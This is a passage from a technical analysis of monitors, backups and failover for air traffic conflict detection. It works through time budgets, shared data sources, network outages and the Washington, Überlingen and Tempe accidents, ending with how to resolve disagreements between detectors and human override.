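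Calibrating on unsafe cases takes a lot of data. The lowest miss rate the method can guarantee from N cases is 1/(N + 1). Feldman and colleagues used 50 unsafe flights per trial, which allows a limit of about 2%. A limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 real or realistically simulated conflicts. Even then, if slow overtakings make up fewer than one conflict in 1,000, the monitor could miss all of them and stay within the limit. The guarantee also depends on new conflicts resembling those in the calibration data, so a change of routes or separation rules could invalidate it.

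The third option, comparing the detector with the closest-approach formula, is the only one of the three that directly checks for missed conflicts. But the formula ignores planned turns, so the detector may be correct when the two disagree. Near airports, a monitor that switched to the backup at every disagreement would switch constantly. If one aircraft turns towards another and both the formula and the detector miss the conflict, they agree and the monitor does not switch.

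The three signals can work together because they respond to different faults. A later section covers how to combine their alerts and which system should prevail when they disagree.

### A budget of 120 seconds

A detector hands over in time if the controller and crews can still act on the backup's warning. The following time budget is illustrative and assumes that the backup could warn two minutes before separation is lost.

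| Step | Seconds | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Radar updates, because the picture lags behind the aircraft | 10 | 110 |
| Controller notices the alert, decides and speaks | 15 | 95 |
| Pilot reads back the instruction and begins to act | 15 | 80 |
| Aircraft manoeuvres | 40 | 40 |

An aircraft that climbs at 2,000 feet a minute needs 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, so the last row includes only 10 seconds for it to start climbing. The remaining 40 seconds have to cover both noticing that the detector has failed and switching to the backup. At a closing speed of 480 knots, the aircraft come 5.3 miles closer in those 40 seconds.

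Suppose the radar updates every 5 seconds and the monitor trips after three suspicious updates in a row. It trips 10 seconds after the first of them, leaving 30 of the 40 seconds available. A backup that is already running can then warn almost at once, but one that first needs five updates to work out where the aircraft are going takes another 20 seconds, leaving 10. If the radar updates every 10 seconds, tripping the monitor and waiting for this slower backup take 60 seconds in total, so the warning comes too late.

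If the original warning is shorter, the lost time comes out of the same 40 seconds, because the other steps can't shrink much. If an aircraft turns unexpectedly and the backup could give only 90 seconds' warning, the monitor's three updates use up all the remaining time. Medium-term detection with 20 minutes' warning leaves almost 19 minutes after the same 80 seconds for people and aircraft, provided that the monitor also looks that far ahead.

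Late detection helped little in Tsai and Hariri's results. One of their monitors checked the car's current state without predicting what would happen next. It detected faults in 41% of runs, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor, because the intervention often came after the mission was already in trouble.

### False trips and repeated switching

Waiting for three updates adds a 10-second delay, but acting on a single update produces false trips. With an update every 5 seconds, a monitor makes 17,280 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 causes a false trip, that is 1.7 false trips a day, or about 630 a year. If the detector really fails once a year, staff who see a trip have good reason to assume it is false.

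Errors in successive checks are not independent, because consecutive updates show nearly the same encounter. If an aircraft's planned turn causes the monitor to make an error at one update, it will probably do so at the next two. Requiring three errors in a row would reduce the rate to one in a trillion only if the errors were independent. In practice, this requirement removes brief radar errors but not mistakes about geometry.

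The acceptable number of false trips depends on the consequences of each one. Shapiro lists the priorities of Auto GCAS in order as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". An unnecessary 5 g pull could injure a pilot or break up a formation, so the designers of Auto GCAS delay the recovery as long as they can. A false trip that switches from one conflict detector to another may only cause some extra nuisance alerts. The consequences are worse if the primary is a decision-support tool, because controllers may then have to reduce traffic every time the monitor trips.

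A monitor close to its threshold may also switch back and forth between the primary and the backup, much as the VISTA bobbed near its altitude limit. An alert would then appear and vanish, or the controller might get opposite suggestions a few seconds apart. Designers can set separate thresholds for leaving the primary and returning to it. For example, the system might switch to the backup when the recoverable margin falls below 20 seconds and return only when it exceeds 40. Designers can also require a supervisor to approve the return, which gives engineers time to find out why the monitor tripped.

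Mallard has a similar rule for its own decisions. Once it has moved an aircraft to the right to solve a conflict, later changes may move it further right but not back to the left until the conflict has passed. This stops the search from alternating between two incompatible solutions, but it also rules out a reversal that might have been better.

### Starting without the traffic picture

A backup that starts at failover may have the latest radar positions but no earlier ones. The closest-approach formula also needs each aircraft's velocity, and two positions a few seconds apart give only a rough estimate of it.

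The pair of aircraft from the first section will pass 4 miles apart in 2.5 minutes. If the measured sideways gap between them is typically wrong by 0.05 miles at each update, the difference between two updates is typically wrong by about 0.07 miles. Over 5 seconds, that produces a sideways speed error of 51 knots, which shifts the predicted passing distance by about 2 miles. The backup therefore can't distinguish a pass at 4 miles, which is a conflict, from one at 6 miles, which is not. Over 20 seconds, the same measurement error shifts the predicted distance by only about half a mile. Some surveillance systems send the aircraft's velocity along with its position, which shortens the wait for a usable prediction.

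Besides velocity, the backup may lack controllers' instructions, such as a clearance to stop climbing at a particular level or a command to switch off alerts for a military formation. Without these, it may give alerts for aircraft that will level off in time, or for every pair in the formation. The controller would have to dismiss these unnecessary alerts just after a failure, when another alert might be for a real conflict that the primary missed.

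A hot standby avoids the delay, and a feed of controllers' instructions provides the remaining data it needs. However, any error in the live tracks also affects the standby.

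## Separate data sources and shared blind spots

A wrong track causes errors in a backup detector whatever algorithm it uses. Only a separate way of locating the aircraft can reveal that the track is wrong. Air traffic services commonly use four location methods, but these depend on much of the same equipment.

### What each source measures

Primary radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after one millisecond has travelled 300 km there and back, so the aircraft is 150 km (about 81 nautical miles) away. The antenna's direction gives the bearing. The aircraft needs no equipment, but most primary radars do not provide its identity or altitude. Hills, rain and flocks of birds also produce echoes.

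Secondary radar sends a signal that the aircraft's transponder answers. A Mode A reply contains a four-digit code, Mode C adds the altitude, and Mode S adds a unique address and data such as airspeed and heading, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

Multilateration uses the same transmissions but needs no rotating antenna. Several ground receivers record when a reply arrives. If it reaches one receiver a microsecond later than another, the aircraft is 300 metres further from the receiver that heard it later. Each pair of receivers narrows the position to a curve, and the aircraft is where the curves cross. The receivers' clocks must agree, because a clock error of one microsecond changes the measured difference in distance by 300 metres. Some systems synchronise their clocks by satellite navigation.

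With ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), an aircraft calculates its position from satellite navigation and broadcasts it at least once a second. Ground stations and other aircraft with the right equipment receive the broadcast. Since January 2020, US rules have required aircraft to broadcast in most controlled airspace, with exceptions for some sensitive government flights, but they do not require aircraft to receive broadcasts.

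| Source | How it finds the position | What the aircraft must have | What can remove or corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | Echo time and antenna direction | Nothing | High ground, weather, unwanted echoes |
| Secondary radar | Reply time and antenna direction | Working transponder | Transponder off or faulty |
| Multilateration | Differences in arrival time | Working transponder | Clock errors, too few receivers in range |
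| ADS-B | Satellite navigation | Satellite receiver and transmitter | Jamming, false signals, broadcast switched off |

If a transponder fails completely, controllers usually lose three of the four sources, because most airliners send ADS-B through the transponder too. They also lose the airborne layer. TCAS and ACAS X give no protection against an aircraft with no working transponder or ADS-B, according to an FAA table reproduced by the NTSB.

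Altitude data has less redundancy, because all the sources that report it normally take it from the aircraft's own pressure sensors. The Army helicopter in the Washington collision, described below, had three barometric altimeters, but only the one on the right side of the cockpit fed the transponder. Its two radar altimeter displays shared a single receiver.

Suppose an airliner's altitude reading is 600 feet too high. The crew level off at an indicated 32,000 feet, which is really 31,400, above another aircraft at 31,000. Every screen shows them 1,000 feet apart, but the actual gap is 400. STCA, medium-term detection and TCAS all use the wrong altitude, and primary radar can't reveal the error. Many ADS-B messages also include a height calculated from satellites, and a program that compared it with the reported altitude would expose the error.

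### How a tracker combines the sources

A tracker is the program that turns separate reports into one track for each aircraft. It predicts where the aircraft should be, matches new reports to the prediction, rejects any that are too far away, and averages the rest. The more precise source gets more weight. For two independent reports x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best average is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

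Suppose radar is typically wrong by 0.2 miles and ADS-B by 0.02 miles. The weights are then 25 and 2,500, so ADS-B gets 99% of the weight. The track is very accurate on a normal day, but if the ADS-B position is wrong by 2 miles, the radar only reduces the error to 1.98 miles.

The rejection step is meant to prevent this. If the tracker discards reports more than 0.6 miles from its prediction, it ignores a sudden jump of 2 miles. But it accepts a false position that drifts away by 0.05 miles per update, because each prediction comes from the false reports before it. After about a dozen updates, the radar reports are more than 0.6 miles from the prediction, and the tracker starts to reject them.

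Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate radar track and comparing it with the combined one. A lasting gap between the two would trigger a warning. This requires extra processing and causes some false warnings, since radar lags behind a turning aircraft.

Interference with satellite navigation can produce both kinds of error. Jamming overwhelms the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. The tracker can detect that the ADS-B reports have stopped or that the aircraft has marked them as inaccurate, and it falls back on radar. Spoofing replaces the satellite signals with counterfeit ones, so the aircraft broadcasts a wrong position that may look valid.

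GPS jamming or spoofing can affect every aircraft in an area at once, which makes it a common-cause failure. The effect of spoofing on conflict detection depends on how the reported positions change. If they all shift 2 miles east, the distances between aircraft remain correct and the detector still finds conflicts, although aircraft may stray into the wrong airspace. If only one aircraft in a pair appears to move, the detector may miss a real conflict. If all the aircraft report the same false position, the detector produces alerts for aircraft that are nowhere near each other.

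TCAS avoids this problem because it measures the distance to other aircraft by interrogating their transponders. ACAS X uses ADS-B as well as these interrogations. According to the FAA table, if an aircraft broadcasts ADS-B but has no transponder, ACAS Xa gives only a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots without telling them what to do. This limit is sensible because a command based on a spoofed position could steer an airliner towards other traffic.

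### Falling back on a poorer source

When a service loses its best source, it may still have a picture of the traffic, but an older and less accurate one. Suppose an approach control unit loses a radar 20 miles away that updates every 5 seconds, and switches to one 100 miles away that updates every 12. An aircraft at 240 knots flies a third of a mile between updates from the first radar and 0.8 miles between updates from the second. A bearing error of 0.1 degrees shifts the aircraft's measured position by 0.03 miles at 20 miles and by 0.17 miles at 100.

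The rules require more separation when surveillance is poorer. In the United States, controllers can generally space aircraft as close as 3 miles apart within 40 miles of a single radar, and 5 miles apart farther out. At 150 knots, 3-mile gaps allow 50 arrivals an hour and 5-mile gaps allow 30, before any extra spacing behind heavy aircraft. Without any surveillance, controllers have to rely on pilots' position reports and may need ten minutes between aircraft on the same route, which is 80 miles at 480 knots.

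The change is hardest at the start, because aircraft that were legally 3 miles apart suddenly break the 5-mile minimum. Controllers have to spread them out while working with poorer surveillance data. Limiting new arrivals gives them time. NATS did this on 30 July 2025 while it switched to a backup system after a radar-related fault.

The detector also needs new settings. If STCA keeps its 3-mile threshold after controllers change to 5-mile separation, it will give no alert for two aircraft that will pass 4 miles apart. A geometric detector may need a shorter warning time. If a poorer source raises the error in an aircraft's sideways speed from 1 knot to 10, the error in its position 20 minutes ahead grows from a third of a mile to 3.3 miles. Engineers could restore the original accuracy by limiting predictions to 2 minutes ahead, but the detector would then no longer provide medium-term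 detection.

### Philadelphia's two lines

Surveillance sources that detect aircraft independently may send their data through the same cable on the ground, so one failure could cut a centre off from all of them while they are still working. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, states that every radar return displayed to a controller and every clearance delivered to a pilot passes through that network.

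The FAA's approach control facility in Philadelphia, which also handles Newark's traffic, lost both its lines on 21 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Flights disrupted across the U.S. Northeast due to technical problems* (2026) reported the first official account. A circuit on the primary line failed that morning, and when the system tried to switch to the backup fibre, staff found that someone had cut it. The cut would have been a dormant failure, the kind that regular testing can reveal.

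Officials later gave a different sequence of events. According to The Straits Times' *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*, the primary had been producing error messages, so on 20 September the FAA switched to the backup at L3Harris's suggestion to let engineers work on the primary. The backup was already in use when a New Jersey Transit contractor accidentally cut it the next day, and a test on Sunday would have found nothing wrong with it.

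In the revised account, Philadelphia was vulnerable because it had only one usable line that day. Suppose builders cut a particular line once in ten years. The chance of a cut on any given day is then about one in 3,650. If some facility in the country is running on its backup every day, a cut will disconnect one of them about once in ten years, even though the risk looks acceptable for any one short repair. The FAA could reduce the risk by adding a third path before it takes a line out of service.

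After earlier outages in Philadelphia, the FAA announced more protection there in July 2025, including two separate fibre paths and a temporary satellite backup (Ryan, 2026, *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*). These measures did not prevent the disruption in September, which also affected some radio frequencies.

The FAA stopped flights bound for Philadelphia at about 9:48 a.m., and normal service began to return at about 2:45 p.m., according to PhillyVoice's *What caused the FAA to ground flights heading to the Philly airport* (2026). Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America* reported that Newark had no arriving commercial flights for about eight hours. About 9,500 US flights were late or cancelled that day. The FAA's Bryan Bedford estimated that the fibre would take 13 hours to repair, so engineers also prepared a new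 circuit for the primary line.

### A fault that used the backup

Adding cables does not protect against a fault that can travel through all of them. L3Harris (2025) advertised a pair of cable rings for 20 of the FAA's en-route centres, with lines that enter by different routes. This protects a centre if a digger cuts one line. But on 13 November 2026, a flood of messages made communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centres and led to the nationwide ground stop.

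WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports Bedford's account to Congress of how the disruption began. A technician was replacing copper wire with fibre at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A first attempt to install a new router had failed on 21 October. On the second attempt, an undetected fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself. The technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade on the backup copper line that spread across the network.

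The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The attempts overwhelmed the older routers that carried radar and radio data. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and controllers guided them down using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked.

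The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. WOKV's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reported that the FAA's finding was still preliminary. Bedford also cited a router failure in November 2009, after which the agency introduced procedures for testing network changes, but he did not think they had been effective.

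Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble, but even if one installation in 25 went wrong, there would be a 6% chance of 68 successes in a row. If none of the 68 installations was on a faulty line, the record also provides little evidence about how an installation on one would go.

The outage would have impaired a conflict detector of any design. A second detector in the same centre would have received the same broken data stream, and one in another centre would probably have depended on the same network. Technicians stopped the flood by blocking traffic from the sites they suspected and disabling a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. A network with separate sections could have contained the flood sooner, but controllers need data from neighbouring areas, so designers cannot isolate the sections completely.

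### The Washington collision

The opposite problem occurs when data arrives and detectors give warnings, but the aircraft still collide. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. Three presentations by NTSB investigators, all titled *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, describe the failed defences: Brian Soper (2026) covers air traffic control, Katherine Wilson (2026) the controllers' performance, and Caleb Wagner (2026) the aircraft's equipment.

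| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Visual separation | The controller relied on the helicopter's crew to see and avoid the jet |
| Controller's conflict alert | First sounded 26 seconds before the collision, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart |
| TCAS traffic advisory in the jet | Came about 20 seconds before the collision |
| TCAS command to climb or descend | None, because the jet was too low |
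| ADS-B between the aircraft | The helicopter was not broadcasting, and the jet could not receive |

The other systems could still detect the helicopter. TCAS can give an advisory only about an aircraft whose transponder replies, so the jet's advisory shows that the helicopter's transponder was replying. Niles notes in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that the helicopter's ADS-B broadcast was not working. On that type of transponder, the crew can switch off the broadcast while leaving the ordinary replies on.

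An ADS-B receiver in the jet might still have helped. US ground stations send aircraft with these receivers the radar positions of nearby aircraft that don't broadcast ADS-B. The jet's crew could then have seen the helicopter on a traffic display, perhaps with an arrow showing its direction of flight, which most TCAS displays lack. This would have displayed existing ground radar data better, but it would not have added an independent source. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could give traffic warnings, but the NTSB (2026) could not determine whether the tablets were on and set to do so.

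TCAS worked as designed. It gives no commands below 900 feet above the ground on descent or 1,100 feet on climb, where it tells pilots only that traffic is near. Crews learn not to manoeuvre on such an advisory alone. The designers chose these limits because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger commands in aircraft that were about to land. Mode S transponders now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which could reduce these nuisance alerts, but nobody lowered the limits.

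Nuisance alerts also weakened the controller's layer of protection. Wilson reports that conflict alerts were common at the Washington tower and looked the same regardless of the conflict's severity, so investigators worried that controllers had become used to them. The controller was also handling helicopters and airliners together, which raised the workload. Soper thinks the controller should have warned both crews, which might have given them time to avoid each other.

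The two layers therefore shared a weakness, although one used ground radar and the other used interrogations from the jet. Close traffic near an airport sets off so many unneeded alerts that designers suppress some and people discount others. More accurate surveillance could reduce these alerts, but a third detector also prone to them would have added another alert to discount. In this accident, the conflict alert and TCAS both detected the danger without ADS-B, so the missing broadcast does not by itself explain the collision.

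In Wagner's simulations, the jet's crew would have received the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier with ACAS Xa in place of TCAS. ACAS Xa currently has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS. When the investigators lowered its limit for commands to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. A developmental helicopter version, ACAS Xr, cut the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's TCAS.

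Those results make a good case for revising the limits, but they cover only this encounter. With a lower limit, some crews would also get unneeded commands shortly before touchdown. Investigators would have to test it on a large set of ordinary landings to find out how often. The NTSB notes that no ACAS Xa system was in service when it published its report, although the standard dates from 2018.

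### What bad data does to a learned detector

With a geometric detector, engineers can calculate how an input error affects the output. The 10-knot speed error above becomes a 3.3-mile position error after 20 minutes, whichever aircraft is involved. A trained network has no equally simple rule. A large error may have no effect on its output in one encounter, while a small error changes the output in another, so engineers have to measure the effect.

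Switching data sources is a particular concern because it changes the character of the data as well as its accuracy. Suppose engineers train a network on ADS-B tracks with a position every second, and the service then falls back on radar with a position every 12 seconds. If the tracker fills the gaps by extending each aircraft's last known course, the network receives unusually smooth, straight tracks. In its training data, such tracks may have indicated steady cruise with no turn coming. The network could then become more confident that there is no conflict, even though it has less information.

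The closest-approach formula would miss the turn too, but its users know that it assumes a straight path, so they can add a buffer when updates are slow. This advantage is inferred from how the two detectors work rather than from a measured comparison, and a network that has learned the usual turns might still do better.

Designers can prepare a learned detector by deleting, delaying and distorting some of its training data, and by giving it an input that identifies the current source. But if the training data contains too many poor tracks, the detector may learn to give less weight to good ones and could perform worse on normal days.

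A fair test would replay the same recorded encounters through both detectors, changing one thing at a time, as Wagner did with the collision. One run would remove ADS-B, another would slow radar updates to one every 12 seconds, and another would make one aircraft's position drift slowly. A further run should add a 600-foot altitude error, which neither detector can be expected to notice from the track alone. Testers would count missed and nuisance alerts in each run against what the aircraft actually did. If both detectors miss the same conflicts in the altitude run, the service needs an independent height measurement more than a third algorithm.

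## Disagreement between systems and the right to override

An air traffic service with two detectors needs a rule for when only one detects a conflict. It can alert the controller if either one does, or only if both do.

Suppose a learned detector, A, misses 1% of real conflicts and gives nuisance alerts in 2% of safe encounters. A simpler geometric detector, B, misses 5% and gives nuisance alerts in 1%. If their errors are independent, a system that alerts when either detector fires misses 0.05% of conflicts (1% × 5%), because both detectors have to miss. It stays silent in a safe encounter only when both detectors do, which happens 97.02% of the time (98% × 99%), so it gives nuisance alerts in the other 2.98% of safe encounters.

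A system that alerts only when both detectors detect a conflict catches 99% × 95%, or 94.05%, of conflicts and misses 5.95%, but it gives nuisance alerts in only 0.02% of safe encounters.

Safe encounters far outnumber conflicts, so even a small difference in the nuisance rate greatly changes the number of nuisance alerts. The table assumes 100,000 encounters, of which 100 are real conflicts.

| Rule | Conflicts missed | Nuisance alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
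|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| B alone | 5 | 999 | 1 in 12 |
| Either fires | 0.05 | 2,977 | 1 in 31 |
| Both fire | 6 | 20 | 4 in 5 |

### How correlation changes the choice

Two detectors rarely fail independently. Suppose B misses half of the conflicts that A misses, instead of 5% of them. A system that alerts when either detector fires then misses 0.5% of conflicts, ten times as many as before, while one that requires both to fire misses 5.5%, slightly fewer. Whatever the correlation, the miss rates under the two rules add up to 6%, the sum of the detectors' own rates, and the nuisance rates add up to 3%. Positive correlation brings the rates under the two rules closer together. In the extreme case, B misses every conflict that A misses, and alerting when either fires catches no more conflicts than A does alone.

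Shared nuisance alerts do the most damage to the rule that requires both detectors to alert. If half of B's nuisance alerts coincide with A's, that rule produces about 500 nuisance alerts instead of 20, and the share of its alerts that are real falls from about 82% to 16%.

The rule also affects how controllers respond. A controller who gets 30 nuisance alerts for every real one learns that ignoring an alert is usually harmless, and investigators feared this had happened at the Washington tower. Checking each alert also takes attention away from other aircraft. Compared with A alone, alerting when either system fires catches about one more conflict in 100 but adds 979 nuisance alerts. That gain disappears if the extra alerts lead the controller to dismiss one more real alert in 100.

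Designers could use an urgent alert when both detectors fire and a quieter alert when only one does. If the detectors' errors were independent, the quieter alerts would include about 6 of the 100 conflicts and nearly 3,000 nuisance alerts. Only one in 500 would be real, so controllers would soon stop looking at them.

Sorting these alerts by the time left before the conflict works better. When a possible conflict is 20 minutes away, the system can hold back an alert from one detector for a few radar updates to check whether the other detector also predicts the conflict. Two minutes before a loss of separation, it can't wait, so the case for alerting when either detector fires is stronger. Engineers can also learn from the disagreements, because each one means at least one detector was wrong.

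These rules work for alerts but not for commands, because a pilot ordered both to climb and to descend can do only one.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard. The German air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

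The aircraft were over Germany but under the control of the Zurich centre. Technicians there were changing its sector boundaries that night, and at 21:13 UTC they switched the controllers' screens to a fallback radar computer. On the fallback, the horizontal separation minimum rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles, the screens no longer matched new radar targets to flight plans automatically, and the visual STCA alert disappeared. The main computer kept running, and its audible alert still reached a loudspeaker through a separate connection.

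The controller remembered the wider minimum but did not know that he had lost the visual alert, and nothing on the screen indicated it. He had not read the notices about the maintenance, but they did not explain this effect either. He was also alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, so he had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies. The main telephone lines were off for the maintenance and the bypass system had a fault, so he lost more time trying to call Friedrichshafen.

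Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | STCA at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre warns its controller |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | Zurich's audible STCA alert sounds once, and nobody hears it |
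| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, and the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The missing visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. To keep the prescribed separation with a normal descent, the controller had to give his order at least 103 seconds before the collision. The alert would therefore have left him about 45 seconds to notice the conflict and decide what to do. The audible alert sounded only when the aircraft were 6.5 miles apart, after he had given his first order.

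Either defence alone would have prevented the collision. The BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not intervened, because only the Tupolev would then have descended. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

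TCAS could reverse a command if a crew did the opposite, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals. For example, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction already. The two aircraft were descending together and never met all the conditions. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, the changed version issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

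### One maintenance job, several lost defences

Karlsruhe's detector worked and gave more than two minutes' warning. The controller there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. This was a common-cause failure, because the same maintenance had removed both Zurich's own visual alert and the telephone line that a neighbouring centre could have used to warn it. When the line came back 55 seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller did not answer the calls. He was dealing with the two aircraft, and nobody had told him that the telephone was working again.

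In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) argues that a risk assessment should have identified these dangers long before the controllers came on duty. He accepts that nobody can prove an assessment would have found them, but a list of what each technician was about to disconnect would have shown that the visual alert and the telephone lines would be off at the same time.

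Johnson also criticises the German recommendations for not reflecting the importance of STCA. His summary of them includes one for minimum STCA requirements at all control units, so they address STCA more than he suggests. He wanted controllers to learn from the accident that STCA is a last resort and may not leave them enough time to act.

The BFU concluded that the fallback radar was technically good enough for safe operation, because controllers must be able to separate aircraft without STCA. That is a reasonable judgement of the equipment, but a fallback also needs enough people to do the work the system no longer does, and the BFU itself found that the night shift had too few controllers.

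### Why pilots now obey the airborne command

Before the accident, the rules did not make clear whether crews should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. Flight International reported that the Tupolev's flight manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all ranked controllers' instructions above a TCAS command. The manual also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, so the crew could not comply with both provisions if the controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. The Boeing operator based its manual on clearer American guidance. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, investigators concluded that each crew acted as it had been trained to.

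In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the TCAS command. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, then changed its procedures to match. The exceptions cover immediate dangers, and FlightGlobal gives collision with terrain as an example.

The rule gives priority to TCAS partly because the units in two equipped aircraft coordinate their commands, so one climbs while the other descends. A controller who doesn't know about those commands has an even chance of contradicting them. TCAS also has more recent data. Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and the update 20 seconds before the collision showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its original level, too small a change to reveal a descent. The next update came 8 seconds before the collision.

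It is more important that crews follow TCAS consistently than that its commands are always right. If a faulty altimeter reading produces a bad command, a crew that obeys could climb towards the other aircraft. But crews rarely have better information in the last half-minute, and a crew that improvises may make a safe pair of manoeuvres dangerous. The priority rule means that crews will follow a few wrong commands, but it lets each crew rely on what the other will do.

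For the same reason, the rule doesn't apply to every pair of systems. A medium-term detector that gives advice 20 minutes ahead leaves the controller time to compare the advice with other evidence, and the controller can reject it without disrupting another aircraft's manoeuvre.

### Showing TCAS commands to controllers

Controllers normally learn of a TCAS command when a pilot reports it by radio. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported the command 23 seconds after receiving it. The captain was flying alone at first because the copilot had left his seat, and then the radio channel was busy. When the crew reported, both pilots began to speak at the same time, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the rest.

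An automatic message from the aircraft would have avoided this delay, and the BFU recommended sending TCAS commands to controllers' screens. This could stop a controller from giving further contrary orders. It would also help when both pilots are too busy to speak, since they fly the manoeuvre before reporting it.

The timing at Überlingen suggests that displaying TCAS commands to the controller would have had limited benefit. He began his first order seven seconds before TCAS issued its commands, so there was nothing to display yet. The times of later radar renewals imply that one occurred 32 seconds before the collision. If that renewal had included the commands, he would have had three seconds to read and understand them before repeating his order. The BFU doubted that he could have found a safe instruction in the time left, even if he had known that both aircraft were descending.

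A display of TCAS commands also doesn't show whether the pilots are obeying them. It would have shown "climb" for the Tupolev while the aircraft was descending. A controller who believed the display would have thought the problem was solved. If the controller had noticed the descent, they would have had to decide whether to intervene in a manoeuvre that controllers are required to leave alone. Under ICAO's procedures, the controller's duty not to interfere depended on the pilot's report, so regulators would have to decide whether an automatic message has the same effect. The technology was another obstacle in 2004, when FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL still had some way to go in proving it.

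The display is a useful supplement because it could prevent contrary orders late in an encounter. It can't replace the priority rule, which also covers orders given before the TCAS command. Engineers should check that the display still works in fallback mode, since Zurich's visual alert did not.

### Tempe and the missing second brake

Designers can avoid disagreement by switching off one of the systems, but then they lose its protection. Uber did this with its self-driving test cars. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

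The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board reported two reasons for this. The Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake controller had no rule for which command to carry out if both systems sent one. The only backup was the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone for much of the journey.

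Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict her path. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so it sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

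At 43 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 26 metres to stop under hard braking. Braking without the one-second wait would probably not have prevented the impact, but it could have greatly reduced the car's speed. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its own braking system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself, but they suggest that Uber had disabled a useful backup.

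After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority in particular situations, and left the factory braking on. Companies that operate without a driver have built the second system into their own designs. Waymo describes a second set of braking equipment and a separate collision avoidance system that monitors the road close to the car and can brake if the main system doesn't respond. Zoox describes a system that runs in parallel with its main driving software, checks the path ahead and can stop the vehicle. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, not from independent tests.

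Conflicting braking commands are easier to reconcile than a command to climb and a command to descend. A car can follow the stronger braking command, which is equivalent to alerting when either detector fires. This also produces more false alarms, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### What a usable override needs

Manual override is a weak safeguard unless the person has authority, a reason to doubt the system, enough time and a control that works. Several of these were missing in each of the two accidents.

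Authority means the rules allow the person to act and colleagues will accept the decision. The Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but he had no assigned role on that flight and the instructor in command had already decided to descend. The Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required coordination with Zurich first. The BFU thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

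A reason to doubt the system has to come from outside the part that has failed. The Zurich controller had no such reason, but the status message EUROCONTROL now requires would provide one. With a learned detector, controllers also need to see what it predicts, such as the two paths and the passing distance, whether or not it raises an alert, so that they can compare the prediction with the radar picture and the clearances they have given.

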